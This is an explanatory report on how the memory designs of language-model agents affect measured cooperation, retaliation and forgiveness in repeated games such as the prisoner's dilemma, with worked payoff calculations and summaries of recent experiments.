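# How agent memory shapes cooperation results in long-running experiments with language models

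## Repeated games, cooperation and what an agent can remember

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can take account of what the others did before. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used such games since the 1950s to work out when self-interested parties will cooperate. More recently, computer scientists have used language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, as the players. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model repeatedly reads a prompt (the text it is given) and chooses an action. Papers on these agents report that some models cooperate for hundreds of rounds and that others keep retaliating for a partner's earlier moves. Whether these results fairly describe a model's character depends on the game and on what the agent could know about its partner when it chose.

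### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. With the most common payoffs, the points work out like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the partner | 0 for you, 5 for the partner |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the partner | 1 for you, 1 for the partner |

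Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two players who each look after their own score both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own move.

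Recent language models mostly defect in a single round, as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 in four games of this type, with instructions to maximise their own points. Nearly all of them defected nearly every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the group, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

### Repetition and the threat of punishment

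Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, because a defection in one round can be punished in later ones. But if both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because a defection there can't be punished. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play 100 rounds in 1950, the pair did not defect in every round.

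Theorists usually avoid a known last round by setting a continuation probability, p, which is the chance that the game goes on after each round. The average game lasts five rounds at p = 0.8 and a hundred at p = 0.99.

Now suppose your partner plays grim trigger. This strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. If you cooperate throughout, you expect

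3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

If you defect now, you collect 5 once. From then on your partner always defects, your best reply is to defect as well, and you get 1 in every later round:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiply through by (1 − p) and this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, or p ≥ 1/2. With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

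p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting in the first round, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting a partner and the payoff for mutual defection. At p = 0.8 the threat is strong enough to deter defection, because cooperating earns 15 points and defecting earns 9. At p = 0.3 the threat is too weak, because cooperating earns about 4.3 points and defecting earns about 5.4.

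Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever p is, and results known as folk theorems show that many intermediate levels of cooperation can be stable too. The theory is therefore consistent with two language-model agents either settling into cooperation at a high p or failing to, so something else must explain which outcome occurs.

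The derivation also assumes that the partner never forgets the defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker version for players who see only the last k rounds. A defection then guarantees only k rounds of punishment, and those rounds alone have to outweigh the gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each punished round, so the guaranteed punishment is enough when p + p² + … + pᵏ is at least 1. One round is never enough, because p is below 1. Two rounds are enough if p is at least about 0.62, and three if p is at least about 0.54. In their experiments, the agents saw three rounds and p was 0.8, well above the required 0.54.

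Tit-for-tat is the famous alternative to the harsh grim trigger strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and tit-for-tat won both. Its reputation has since slipped. It came fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's set-up, and how well any strategy does depends heavily on which others are present.

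Both strategies are fragile when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and they then take turns defecting. Over a long game with occasional errors, their average payoff falls from 3 points a round toward 2.25, which is what two players tossing coins would get with these payoffs. Two grim-trigger players do even worse, because one mistake leads to a long run of mutual defection.

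Tit-for-tat and grim trigger also differ in what an agent must remember. Tit-for-tat requires only the partner's last move, while grim trigger requires the agent to remember one fact for the whole game, whether the partner has ever defected.

### Three other games

Experiments with language models often use three more games with the same conflict. In the public goods game, each of three players has 1 point and either keeps it or puts it in a common pool. The pool grows by half and is then shared equally among all three. A contributed point returns only half a point to its owner, so a player earns more by keeping it, even though everyone gains if everyone contributes.

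In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money that the recipient's business will multiply, and the recipient decides whether to share the proceeds. In these experiments, both decide at the same time.

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a claim from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also gets 2 from the other player. Each player therefore gains by claiming one less than the other, until both claim 2.

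The punishment formula carries over to all of them:

| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff if all defect | Best payoff from defecting alone | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Public goods | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Trust (recipient) | 10 | 4 | 20 | 5/8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1/4 |

The trust game is the most demanding, because a recipient who keeps everything doubles its payoff in a single round. Even so, the two main studies here used continuation probabilities above every figure in the last column. Tewolde and colleagues used 0.8, and *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 0.99 with a cap of 500 rounds. So if agents in these experiments stop cooperating, it is not because the expected future is too short for punishment to deter them.

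### An agent's past is text in its prompt

Unlike a human player, who remembers earlier rounds, a language model keeps nothing between calls. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay the same throughout experiments like these. When the program calls the model for round 8, the model has no information about round 7 unless the program has put some in the new prompt. Chat products that advertise a memory work the same way, with software that saves some text and puts part of it into later prompts. The context window limits how much text a model can read at once, and anything outside it has no effect on the next action.

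Liu and colleagues used a simple prompt. It states the agent's player number, the round number, the rules, and the 99% probability that another round will follow. It then lists past results, with one short entry per round recording each player's choice and the resulting points. The agent writes brief reasoning and ends with its move. The program builds the prompt from scratch for the next round.

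The entries record moves and payoffs but not the reasoning the agent wrote when it made those moves. If an agent defects in round 7 to test its partner, intending to go back to cooperating, then in round 8 it sees only that it defected and has to guess why, much as it guesses at its partner's motives.

Liu and colleagues also ran a condition with no past rounds in the prompt. They accurately describe its 500 rounds as "effectively independent one-shot games". An agent in that condition cannot retaliate because it cannot see earlier moves, so no model can play tit-for-tat or grim trigger there.

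In this report, "memory architecture" means everything that determines which past events reach the agent's prompt, and in what form. The simplest design is a history window, which shows the agent the most recent rounds word for word. Other designs select stored events by some score or have a model summarize them.

Disposition, the other half of the comparison, is a model's own tendency to cooperate, retaliate or forgive across settings. Cooperation in one experiment is not enough to establish a disposition to cooperate, because the behaviour also has to persist when the game, the partner and the memory architecture change.

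### Measuring retaliation and forgiveness

Papers most often report the cooperation rate, the share of an agent's choices that are cooperative. The rate depends on which choices count as cooperative. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5, so an agent that always claims 4 has a cooperation rate of zero. Different patterns of play can also produce the same rate. An agent that cooperates for 250 rounds and then defects for 250 has a rate of 50%, and so does one that alternates between the two throughout.

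Retaliation is defecting in response to a partner's defection, and forgiveness is returning to cooperation after a partner has defected. The standard measure of forgiveness is q, the probability that a player cooperates in the round after its partner defected. The estimate of q is the share of those rounds in which the agent cooperated. If the partner defected 40 times and the agent cooperated in the next round after 10 of those defections, q is 0.25 and the retaliation rate is 0.75.

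In games with occasional mistakes, the highest level of forgiveness, q, that does not give stingier strategies an edge is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these come to one third and one half, so q is one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same formula but puts the result at 25%, which looks like a slip.) Theorists call tit-for-tat with this much forgiveness generous tit-for-tat.

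Tewolde and colleagues calculated how often language models cooperated depending on their co-player's last action. In one condition, every agent met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in their previous round, so q, the probability of cooperating after a partner defects, was between 0 and 0.2. Most of those partners had defected against someone else, so the models were punishing harm to others as much as harm to themselves.

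The rate at which an agent cooperates after its partner defects, q, can be misleading as a measure of forgiveness in two ways. First, an agent that cooperates 80% of the time whatever its partner does has a q of 0.8, but it is not forgiving because it is not reacting to its partner. Detecting this requires comparing q with the agent's rate of cooperation after its partner *cooperated*. Second, q looks only one round back. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a q of zero, yet Axelrod listed forgiveness among the virtues of tit-for-tat because it cooperates again as soon as its partner does, whereas grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Telling them apart requires following the agent for several rounds after its partner has gone back to cooperating.

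An agent could have a fixed rule to defect if the prompt shows any defection by its partner, and otherwise cooperate. Suppose the partner defects once, in round 5. If the prompt shows the last two rounds, the agent defects in rounds 6 and 7 and cooperates from round 8 on. If it shows the last 80, the agent defects from round 6 through round 85. A researcher watching 50 rounds would call the first agent forgiving and the second a grudge-holder, although both follow the same rule. In one of their experiments, Liu and colleagues call agents that see two past rounds "forgivers" and agents that see 80 "grudge-holders", though both use the same model.

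The agent's rule also matters. An agent that cooperates unless its partner defected twice in a row would have ignored the defection in round 5, even with all 80 rounds in view. We know the imaginary agent's rule, but we can't read a language model's rule in the same way, and an experiment shows only what the model does with the particular record in its prompt. When such an agent keeps retaliating for an old defection, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is the model or the record that the agent's designers gave it.

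## How an agent's record of a partner is built

An agent's record of its partner is built in three steps. The memory system writes a note after an event, may later rewrite, merge or delete it, and selects which notes go into the prompt before the agent's next action. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, call these steps formation, evolution and retrieval. In some designs, ordinary program code does all three. In others, a language model writes the notes, and it is usually the same model that chooses the agent's moves and later receives those notes as a record of the past.

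In an invented example, two agents, Ana and Ben, run a market stall in a simulated town. At noon on each game day, each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to put its takings in a shared box (cooperate) or keep them (defect). The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both share and 1 if both keep. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Both share for eleven days. On the morning of day 12, Ben promises to share again, but at noon it keeps its takings while Ana shares, so Ben gets 5 points and Ana gets 0. The memory architecture determines what Ana's prompt contains about this a day, a week or a month later.

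### A verbatim history window

The simplest program adds one line to a log after each day, with the day number, both choices and the points. On day 13, Ana's prompt contains something like "Day 12: you shared, Ben kept. You got 0, Ben got 5." No model writes or edits the line, and its wording never changes. But it has only the fields that the programmer chose. If the log covers only moves and points, it leaves out Ben's promise to share, so Ana's prompt shows that he defected but not that he lied.

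In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and its prompt shows only the last ten rounds. The paper's stated reason is the player's limited memory capacity. But thirty short entries would fit easily in the context window of any recent model, so the limit is a choice about how much the player should know.

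With a ten-day window, the record of Ben's betrayal on day 12 stays in Ana's prompt, word for word, through day 22 and is gone on day 23. If Ben went back to sharing after day 12, the prompt then contains no record of a defection.

### Scored retrieval

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a town of 25 agents that ran on the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model's context window was too small to hold everything an agent had seen, so the program keeps a memory stream for each agent. The stream is a list of records in plain English, each marked with when it was created and last retrieved. The program adds a record whenever the agent perceives something, however dull ("The refrigerator is empty"). Ana's stream would get a record such as "Ben is keeping the takings from the stall."

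The program keeps every record. Forgetting happens only when it builds a prompt, because it scores all the records and includes the top-ranked ones that fit. The score has three parts:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the score is a plain sum.

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for each game hour since the program last retrieved the record, so after h hours it is 0.995^h.

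When the program creates a record, the model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10, based on how poignant the memory is. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The prompt includes only the record being rated, so the rating for "Ben is keeping the takings from the stall" can't take account of the promise Ben made that morning, which is in a separate record.

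Relevance measures how close a record is in meaning to a query. The model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the record's list and the query's list, so it is highest when the two point in the same direction. The query depends on what the agent is doing. When Ana notices Ben, the program runs two queries on the stream, one about her relationship with him and one about what he is doing now. The relationship query should favour records about Ben, including the one from day 12, while a query about the price of bread probably would not.

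The three parts come in different units, so the program rescales each one to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them. This method, min-max scaling, sets the lowest value among the records to 0 and the highest to 1, and places the others in proportion between them.

### When a friendly chat outranks the betrayal

Suppose that, after scaling, the betrayal has an importance of 0.9 and a pleasant chat with Ben has 0.3. (If the ratings in the stream run from 1 to 10, these correspond to about 9 and 4.) Both are equally relevant, with relevance r. The chat has just happened, so its recency is 1. The betrayal happened h hours ago, and the program hasn't retrieved it since. The chat ranks higher when

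1 + 0.3 + r > 0.995^h + 0.9 + r.

The relevance cancels, which leaves 0.995^h < 0.4, or

h > ln 0.4 / ln 0.995 ≈ 183.

So the betrayal outranks any new chat of this kind for about 183 game hours, a little over seven and a half days. After that, a new chat ranks higher, and if the prompt has room for only one of the two records, the betrayal is left out.

The decay factor is one number in the program, and small changes to it matter a lot:

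| Decay factor per hour | Hours until a new chat outranks the betrayal |
|---|---|
| 0.995 (Park and colleagues) | 183 |
| 0.99 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

At 0.9, Ana could have the betrayal at the top of its prompt at noon and a chat above it by bedtime.

The calculation leaves out the effect of retrieval, which changes the answer. Recency decays from the last retrieval, not from the event, so it returns to 1 each time the program puts the betrayal into a prompt. Ana meets Ben every day, so the relationship query may well retrieve the record every day. One retrieval a week would be enough to keep it above every new chat of this importance for as long as the simulation runs.

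Fading is also reversible. Suppose the chat takes place 300 hours after the betrayal and the program retrieves neither record afterwards. The chat ranks higher for about 52 hours. By then its recency has fallen so far that the difference in importance decides the order again, and the betrayal ranks higher. An agent could treat its partner warmly for two days and then coldly, even though the partner did nothing new and the model did not change.

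Relevance can keep the betrayal ranked above the chat permanently. If the betrayal's scaled relevance is 0.4 higher than the chat's, its combined lead from importance and relevance is 1 point, which recency can never make up.

Because of min-max scaling, how long Ben's betrayal stays in Ana's prompt depends partly on the age of records that have nothing to do with Ben. The figure of 183 hours comes from using 0.995^h as the scaled recency, which is about right only if the stream also holds records that the program hasn't retrieved for a month or more. Park and colleagues ran their town for two game days. After 48 hours without retrieval, raw recency is still 0.79, but scaling stretches the range from 0.79 to 1 to cover 0 to 1. In a stream like that, a new chat outranks the betrayal after about 27 hours.

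Other programs use simpler scores. The fishing simulation in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) fetches ten entries by recency and by the phase of the simulation, such as discussion or voting. The score doesn't include importance, so ten newer entries from the right phase would keep even a betrayal from being fetched.

A designer can also bias the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, has students run the same town with a standard memory and with one that has a negativity bias, which gives bad events extra weight. In the example above, raising the betrayal's importance from 0.9 to 1.0 would be a mild bias of this kind and would extend the 183 hours to 240, or ten days.

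### Reflection

Retrieval returns past events but no judgment of the partner. For example, Park and colleagues asked an agent named Klaus to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, the model picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour Klaus passed most often but barely talked to. To get better answers, they added reflections, which are general statements that the model writes from stored records and the program saves in the same stream. With reflections, Klaus picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

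The program adds up the importance ratings of the latest events and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150. Seventeen events rated 9 would be enough, as would 76 events rated 2. The agents in the town reached the threshold two or three times a day. A betrayal rated 9 on day 12 adds only 6% of the threshold, so it does not lead to reflection until other events bring the sum above 150.

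Then the program does the following:

1. It gives the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they can answer.
2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves records with the score described above, including earlier reflections.
3. It numbers those records and asks the model for five insights, with the numbers of the records that support each one.
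4. It stores each insight as a new record, with pointers to its evidence.

One of Klaus's insights was that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with four records as support. One of Ana's might be "Ben can't be relied on with shared money (because of 3, 9, 14)." The model chose the wording, which leaves out the date, the sum and the eleven days of sharing unless the model included them.

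Reflection keeps the original record in the stream and adds insights about the betrayal as new entries. Each insight has its own importance rating and recency, and competes with the original record for space in the prompt. Later insights can draw on earlier ones, moving further from the event each time. Eventually the prompt may contain a judgment of Ben but no record of what happened on day 12. Reflection stores mistaken judgments in the same way as sound ones.

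The trigger can also be a fixed point, such as the end of a game. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to an evil team. After each game, the program reveals all the roles, and the model writes an assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player. An observation can be as simple as "Bob was evil this game". Avalon assigns roles at random, so this describes Bob's role in that game rather than how he tends to behave, but the format doesn't separate the two kinds of information.

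### Rolling summaries

A rolling summary keeps the recent past word for word and replaces everything older with a short text that a model writes. Suppose Ana's program shows at most ten days word for word. After day 10, and every five days after that, it removes the oldest five days and asks the model to write a new summary from them and the current summary.

Day 12 stays in Ana's prompt word for word until the end of day 20. Then the model condenses days 11 to 15, perhaps to "Both usually share. Ben kept the takings once, on day 12, after promising not to." After day 25 the model writes another version from that summary and days 16 to 20, and after day 30 it writes a third. From day 21 on, the model works from its own summary of day 12, not the log, so a detail that one version leaves out can't come back in the next.

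How much a summary loses also depends on its instructions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) lists some variants. A hierarchical summary keeps separate texts for single turns, whole sessions and topics. Task-conditioned compression uses the current question to decide which parts of the history to keep in full detail. Day 12 is more likely to survive if the question is whether to share today than if it is what to have for lunch.

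Some systems keep the original text as a backup. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) describes MemGPT, a 2023 design that continues as a product called Letta. It summarises old messages when they leave the prompt, but also keeps every message in a separate store that the model can search by calling a function. Ana could look up exactly what Ben said on the morning of day 12, but only if the model decided to search, and it would have little reason to if the summary didn't mention a broken promise.

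Park and colleagues considered summarising but chose retrieval. When they condensed all the experiences of Isabella, an agent who runs a café, and asked what she was passionate about, the answer was a bland list of events, collaborations and cleanliness. With retrieval, the answer mentioned the Valentine's Day party she was planning. Their design still includes a summary, though. A model condenses the retrieved records about Ben into a short passage, and the prompt that determines Ana's reaction contains that passage instead of the records.

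### A structured record for each partner

The last design gives each partner a form with fixed fields, which the program or the model updates after each encounter. For Ben, the fields might be a trust level, a list of past acts and a plan for how to respond. The program inserts the whole form into the prompt without ranking its contents, so a chat can't displace the record of the betrayal, but any information that doesn't fit a field is lost immediately.

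In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents keep very short records of one another. Five agents play ten rounds of a game in which they announce their moves before making them. After each round, every agent writes a trust score from 1 to 5 and a brief assessment for each of the others, and the program adds these to that agent's private planning prompt for the next round. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), agents playing the board game Diplomacy label each rival as Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally, and update the labels after each round of negotiation.

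The fields in a record determine what kind of wrong it shows Ben to have committed. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) simulates agents that each see a summary of how truthful their neighbours have been. Such a summary would reflect Ben's broken promise, which the plain log of moves left out, but it would not count against a partner that announced a defection and then defected.

Keeping only a single number can lose even more information. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, each agent keeps a private trust score for every other party. After each episode, the model reads the full transcript and rates the party from 0 (fully untrustworthy) to 1 (fully trustworthy), with 0.5 for no clear evidence. The new score is an exponential moving average, which mixes the old score with the new rating in fixed proportions. Suppose the new rating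 counts for 30%, and Ben's score before day 12 is 0.9. A rating of 0 for the betrayal lowers it to 0.63. Four days of sharing, each rated 1, then raise it to 0.91, which is higher than before the betrayal. An agent that sees only this score can't distinguish Ben from a partner that never cheated.

Other records include some of the reasons. For each opponent, *TriEx* (2026) stores scores on a fixed list of traits, a short description of the opponent's style, and a rationale that ties the latest change to something the opponent did. Explicit Trait Inference, a 2026 method that *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) describes, rates partners on warmth and competence and then freezes the profile for later interactions. The timing of the freeze would matter a great deal to Ben, because a profile frozen on day 11 would never include the betrayal, while one frozen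 on day 13 would include it permanently.

Few records have a field for plans, although agents that retaliate often need one. If Ana keeps its takings on days 13 and 14 as a punishment, a log of moves won't show the reason on day 15. A field that reads "keep the takings on days 13 and 14, then share" would show that the punishment is over. The agents in *The Traitors* (2025), a simulation of a hidden-role game, have something similar, a structured dictionary with entries for suspicions, alliances and strategies. Duffy and colleagues give each player a private strategic diary, and Park and colleagues store plans in the memory stream, where they compete with all other memories for retrieval.

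In many designs, the program and the model each write part of the record. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), the program keeps an objective record of what the agent has experienced, while the model keeps free-form notes on its conclusions and plans, which it may edit once per step. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a society for 15 days, combines an automatic event log with diaries and a relationship record for every other agent. With two sources like these, the log can show one defection while the agent has described the partner in its notes as a habitual cheat. The model then determines which source guides its next move.

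### What current agents use

Scored retrieval is the most common design for agents that run for a long time. Du distinguishes agents that keep all their memory in the prompt, agents that add an external store and a retrieval step, and agents with several layers of storage under a learned or prompted controller. Du calls the second type the workhorse of today's production agents. Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use the 2023 score, which sums recency, importance and relevance. The review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes much the same combination of external stores, retrieval by embedding and reflection in simulated societies. The repeated-game experiments of Liu and colleagues use the plain window, so results from games and simulated towns often come from agents with quite different records of the past.

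Retrieval was originally needed because the history didn't fit in the context window. That reason has weakened now that context windows have grown to a million tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one). Sheverev and colleagues give other reasons not to paste in the whole history. Models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text, which is where one line about day 12 would end up. Rereading the whole history at every step is also slow and expensive, and a raw log doesn't show which facts are out of date.

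The amount of text that a memory returns is also a design choice, and it can change the result of a comparison between systems. Sheverev and colleagues tested eight memory and retrieval systems on questions about scientific papers. One of them, Graphiti, was the clear winner on the first set of questions, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When every system was limited to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti ranked last. The test did not involve cooperation, but the same caution applies when comparing two agents with identical scores if one agent's prompt has room for five records and the other's for fifty.

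Newer products differ mostly in how they handle change. Mem0 has a model extract short facts from each interaction, merge duplicates and update a fact when a new one conflicts with it. Ana's memory could replace "Ben shares the takings" with "Ben keeps the takings" on day 12 and change it back a few days later, leaving no record that Ben had kept them. Zep, which is built on Graphiti, records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. Its store would still show that Ben kept the takings on day 12, even after he had gone back to sharing.

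Surveys are not always reliable evidence about the older systems. Du reports that without reflection, the agents of the 2023 town fell into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues never ran the town without reflection. They ran it once with the full design and removed components only when they interviewed the agents afterwards, because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare.

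Du also asks who decides what to store and what to discard, and calls this perhaps the least discussed part of memory design. Fixed rules in the program are predictable, and the window and the 2023 score both use them. MemGPT leaves many of these decisions to the model, which calls memory functions when its instructions suggest it should. The most recent systems train a model to make the decisions. Memory-R1 does this by rewarding correct answers to later questions, from which the model learns when to add, update or delete an entry. A model trained this way would keep a record of Ben's betrayal if remembering betrayals had helped it answer questions during training, but that reward doesn't teach it whether Ana should hold the betrayal against Ben.

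## Three views of what cooperation results measure

In a repeated game, an agent's memory architecture turns the whole history of the game, h, into a record, m(h), and the model turns that record into an action, f(m(h)). A cooperation rate measures the combined result of both steps, and researchers disagree about what it reflects. On the disposition view, it mostly reflects the model, f, and on the memory view, it mostly reflects the architecture, m. On the joint view, a cooperation rate belongs only to a particular model with a particular memory.

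### The disposition view

This view relies on a controlled comparison. If every model gets the same rules, opponents and record of past rounds, then m is constant, and any differences in play must come from f. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses programmed opponents because they follow the same strategy whichever model they face. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven tournaments run by researchers at King's College London and Oxford, with more than 30,000 decisions. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all received the full game history in every round, and they still played differently.

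The best-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), in which Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games with every earlier round listed in the prompt. GPT-4 was then the largest of the five. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 10 and its partner 0. One opponent was a simple program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with it in round 1 and then defected in every remaining round.

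The partner's single defection in round 1 seems to be why GPT-4 kept defecting, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. Greed could also explain it, because defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 10 points a round instead of 8. But GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, finishing with 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100.

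Akata and colleagues then tested whether the result held when they reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and ran longer games. Across the variations in labels and units, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions that used coins. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 is long superseded, but a pattern that persists through this much rewording is roughly what people mean by a disposition. However, the experiment did not vary the memory: the prompt always contained every round, so the defection in round 1 stayed in the prompt until the end.

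### What five newer models do after a betrayal

Observing games is also a poor way to find out how a model handles betrayal, because its partner may never betray it. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran ten-round games between all pairings of five models, with the full history in the prompt. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round of every game, so all five had the same cooperation rate.

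They also asked each model directly. The prompt explained the rules with neutral labels (L for cooperate, R for defect) and payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, reported one previous round, and asked for a single letter. They asked each question 50 times, and the table shows how many answers were cooperative.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
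|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The five numbers for each model make up what game theorists call a memory-one strategy. Claude's matches the known strategy Forgiver, which defects only in the round after a partner has exploited it. Llama's is close to generous tit-for-tat, with forgiveness of 0.26 compared with the theoretically recommended one third. Gemini's is nearest to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

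GPT-4o plays grim trigger, and the table shows how it can do so while seeing only the last round. Grim trigger requires a player to remember for the whole game that its partner once defected, but the player's own last move can serve as that record. After a betrayal, GPT-4o defects, sees its own defection in the next prompt, and defects again, so it no longer needs to see the partner's original move.

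The table also shows another weakness in q as a measure of forgiveness. For Claude, q is 0 if Claude had cooperated in that round and 1 if it had defected too. A single value of q averages the two, so it depends on how often each situation came up.

Once the strategies are known, we can calculate how they would do against any opponent. Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments between the five sets of inferred strategies, and Claude's came first in 12. I don't read much into the ranking, because strategies that nearly always cooperate with each other all score close to 3 a round, and tiny differences decide the order. In the tournament based on the table above, GPT-5 won with a total of 14.9793 and Claude came second with 14.9792. Forgiver also fails to deter a partner that always defects, which alternates between earning 5 and 1 and so averages 3, as much as it would get by cooperating. If the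 game may end after any round, the defector comes out slightly ahead because the 5 comes first.

One added sentence can change a model's strategy, which is a bigger problem for the disposition view. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence saying that the game ends after each round with probability 1%, Llama's strategy changed from generous to grim, and its cooperative answers in the last three columns fell from 13, 49 and 28 to 0. When they instead added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o no longer cooperated in the first round in any of the 50 trials run with each model.

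Results also differ between laboratories. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o never cooperated in 50 trials run by Pal and colleagues, but it cooperated about half the time in tests by Tewolde and colleagues, who asked for a probability of each move rather than a single letter. Neither experiment involved memory. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found Llama 3 uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated, but its successor, Llama 3.3, is if anything too cooperative in the newer tests.

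A defender can reply that people also play differently when told to win, and we don't conclude from this that they have no character. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first round in all 50 trials when given the same added sentence about maximising points, so how a model reacts to an instruction is a fact about the model. This seems right to me, but it makes a disposition a long list of reactions to circumstances, including the record of past rounds.

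### The memory view

Formally, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every record the player might see. A memory architecture determines which records are possible, and therefore which strategies are possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that sees only the last round can face five situations: the opening round, and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. An agent that sees the last two rounds can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, and one that sees three can face 85. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, it can follow 2⁵ = 32 different strategies when it sees one round and 2²¹, about two million, when it sees two. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, so an agent that sees only one round can't play it, however forgiving the model's choices tend to be.

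Pal and colleagues repeated their questions with the last two rounds in the prompt, so their data show how a longer record changes the same model's choices. In the original test, Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials when only its partner had defected in the latest round. With two rounds shown, it cooperated in 38 of 50 if both players had cooperated in the round before that, and in none if only the partner had defected in that round too. This is close to tit-for-two-tats. The original prompt didn't show whether the partner had defected once or twice in a row, which that strategy depends on.

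Claude changed more. When it saw only the last round, it always went back to cooperating after exploiting its partner. When it saw the last two, it did so only if the partner had exploited it in the earlier round, which made its own defection retaliation. In the other three cases it kept defecting, 50 times out of 50. Claude's choice reversed completely in 5 of the 16 possible two-round histories, from 50 cooperative answers to none.

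This comparison is slightly uncertain because the published template for the two-round prompt uses the same formula for the partner's points in the last round as for the agent's own. This is probably a misprint, but if the real prompts contained it, an exploited agent would have read that both players got 0, and some of the change would be due to that rather than to the extra round.

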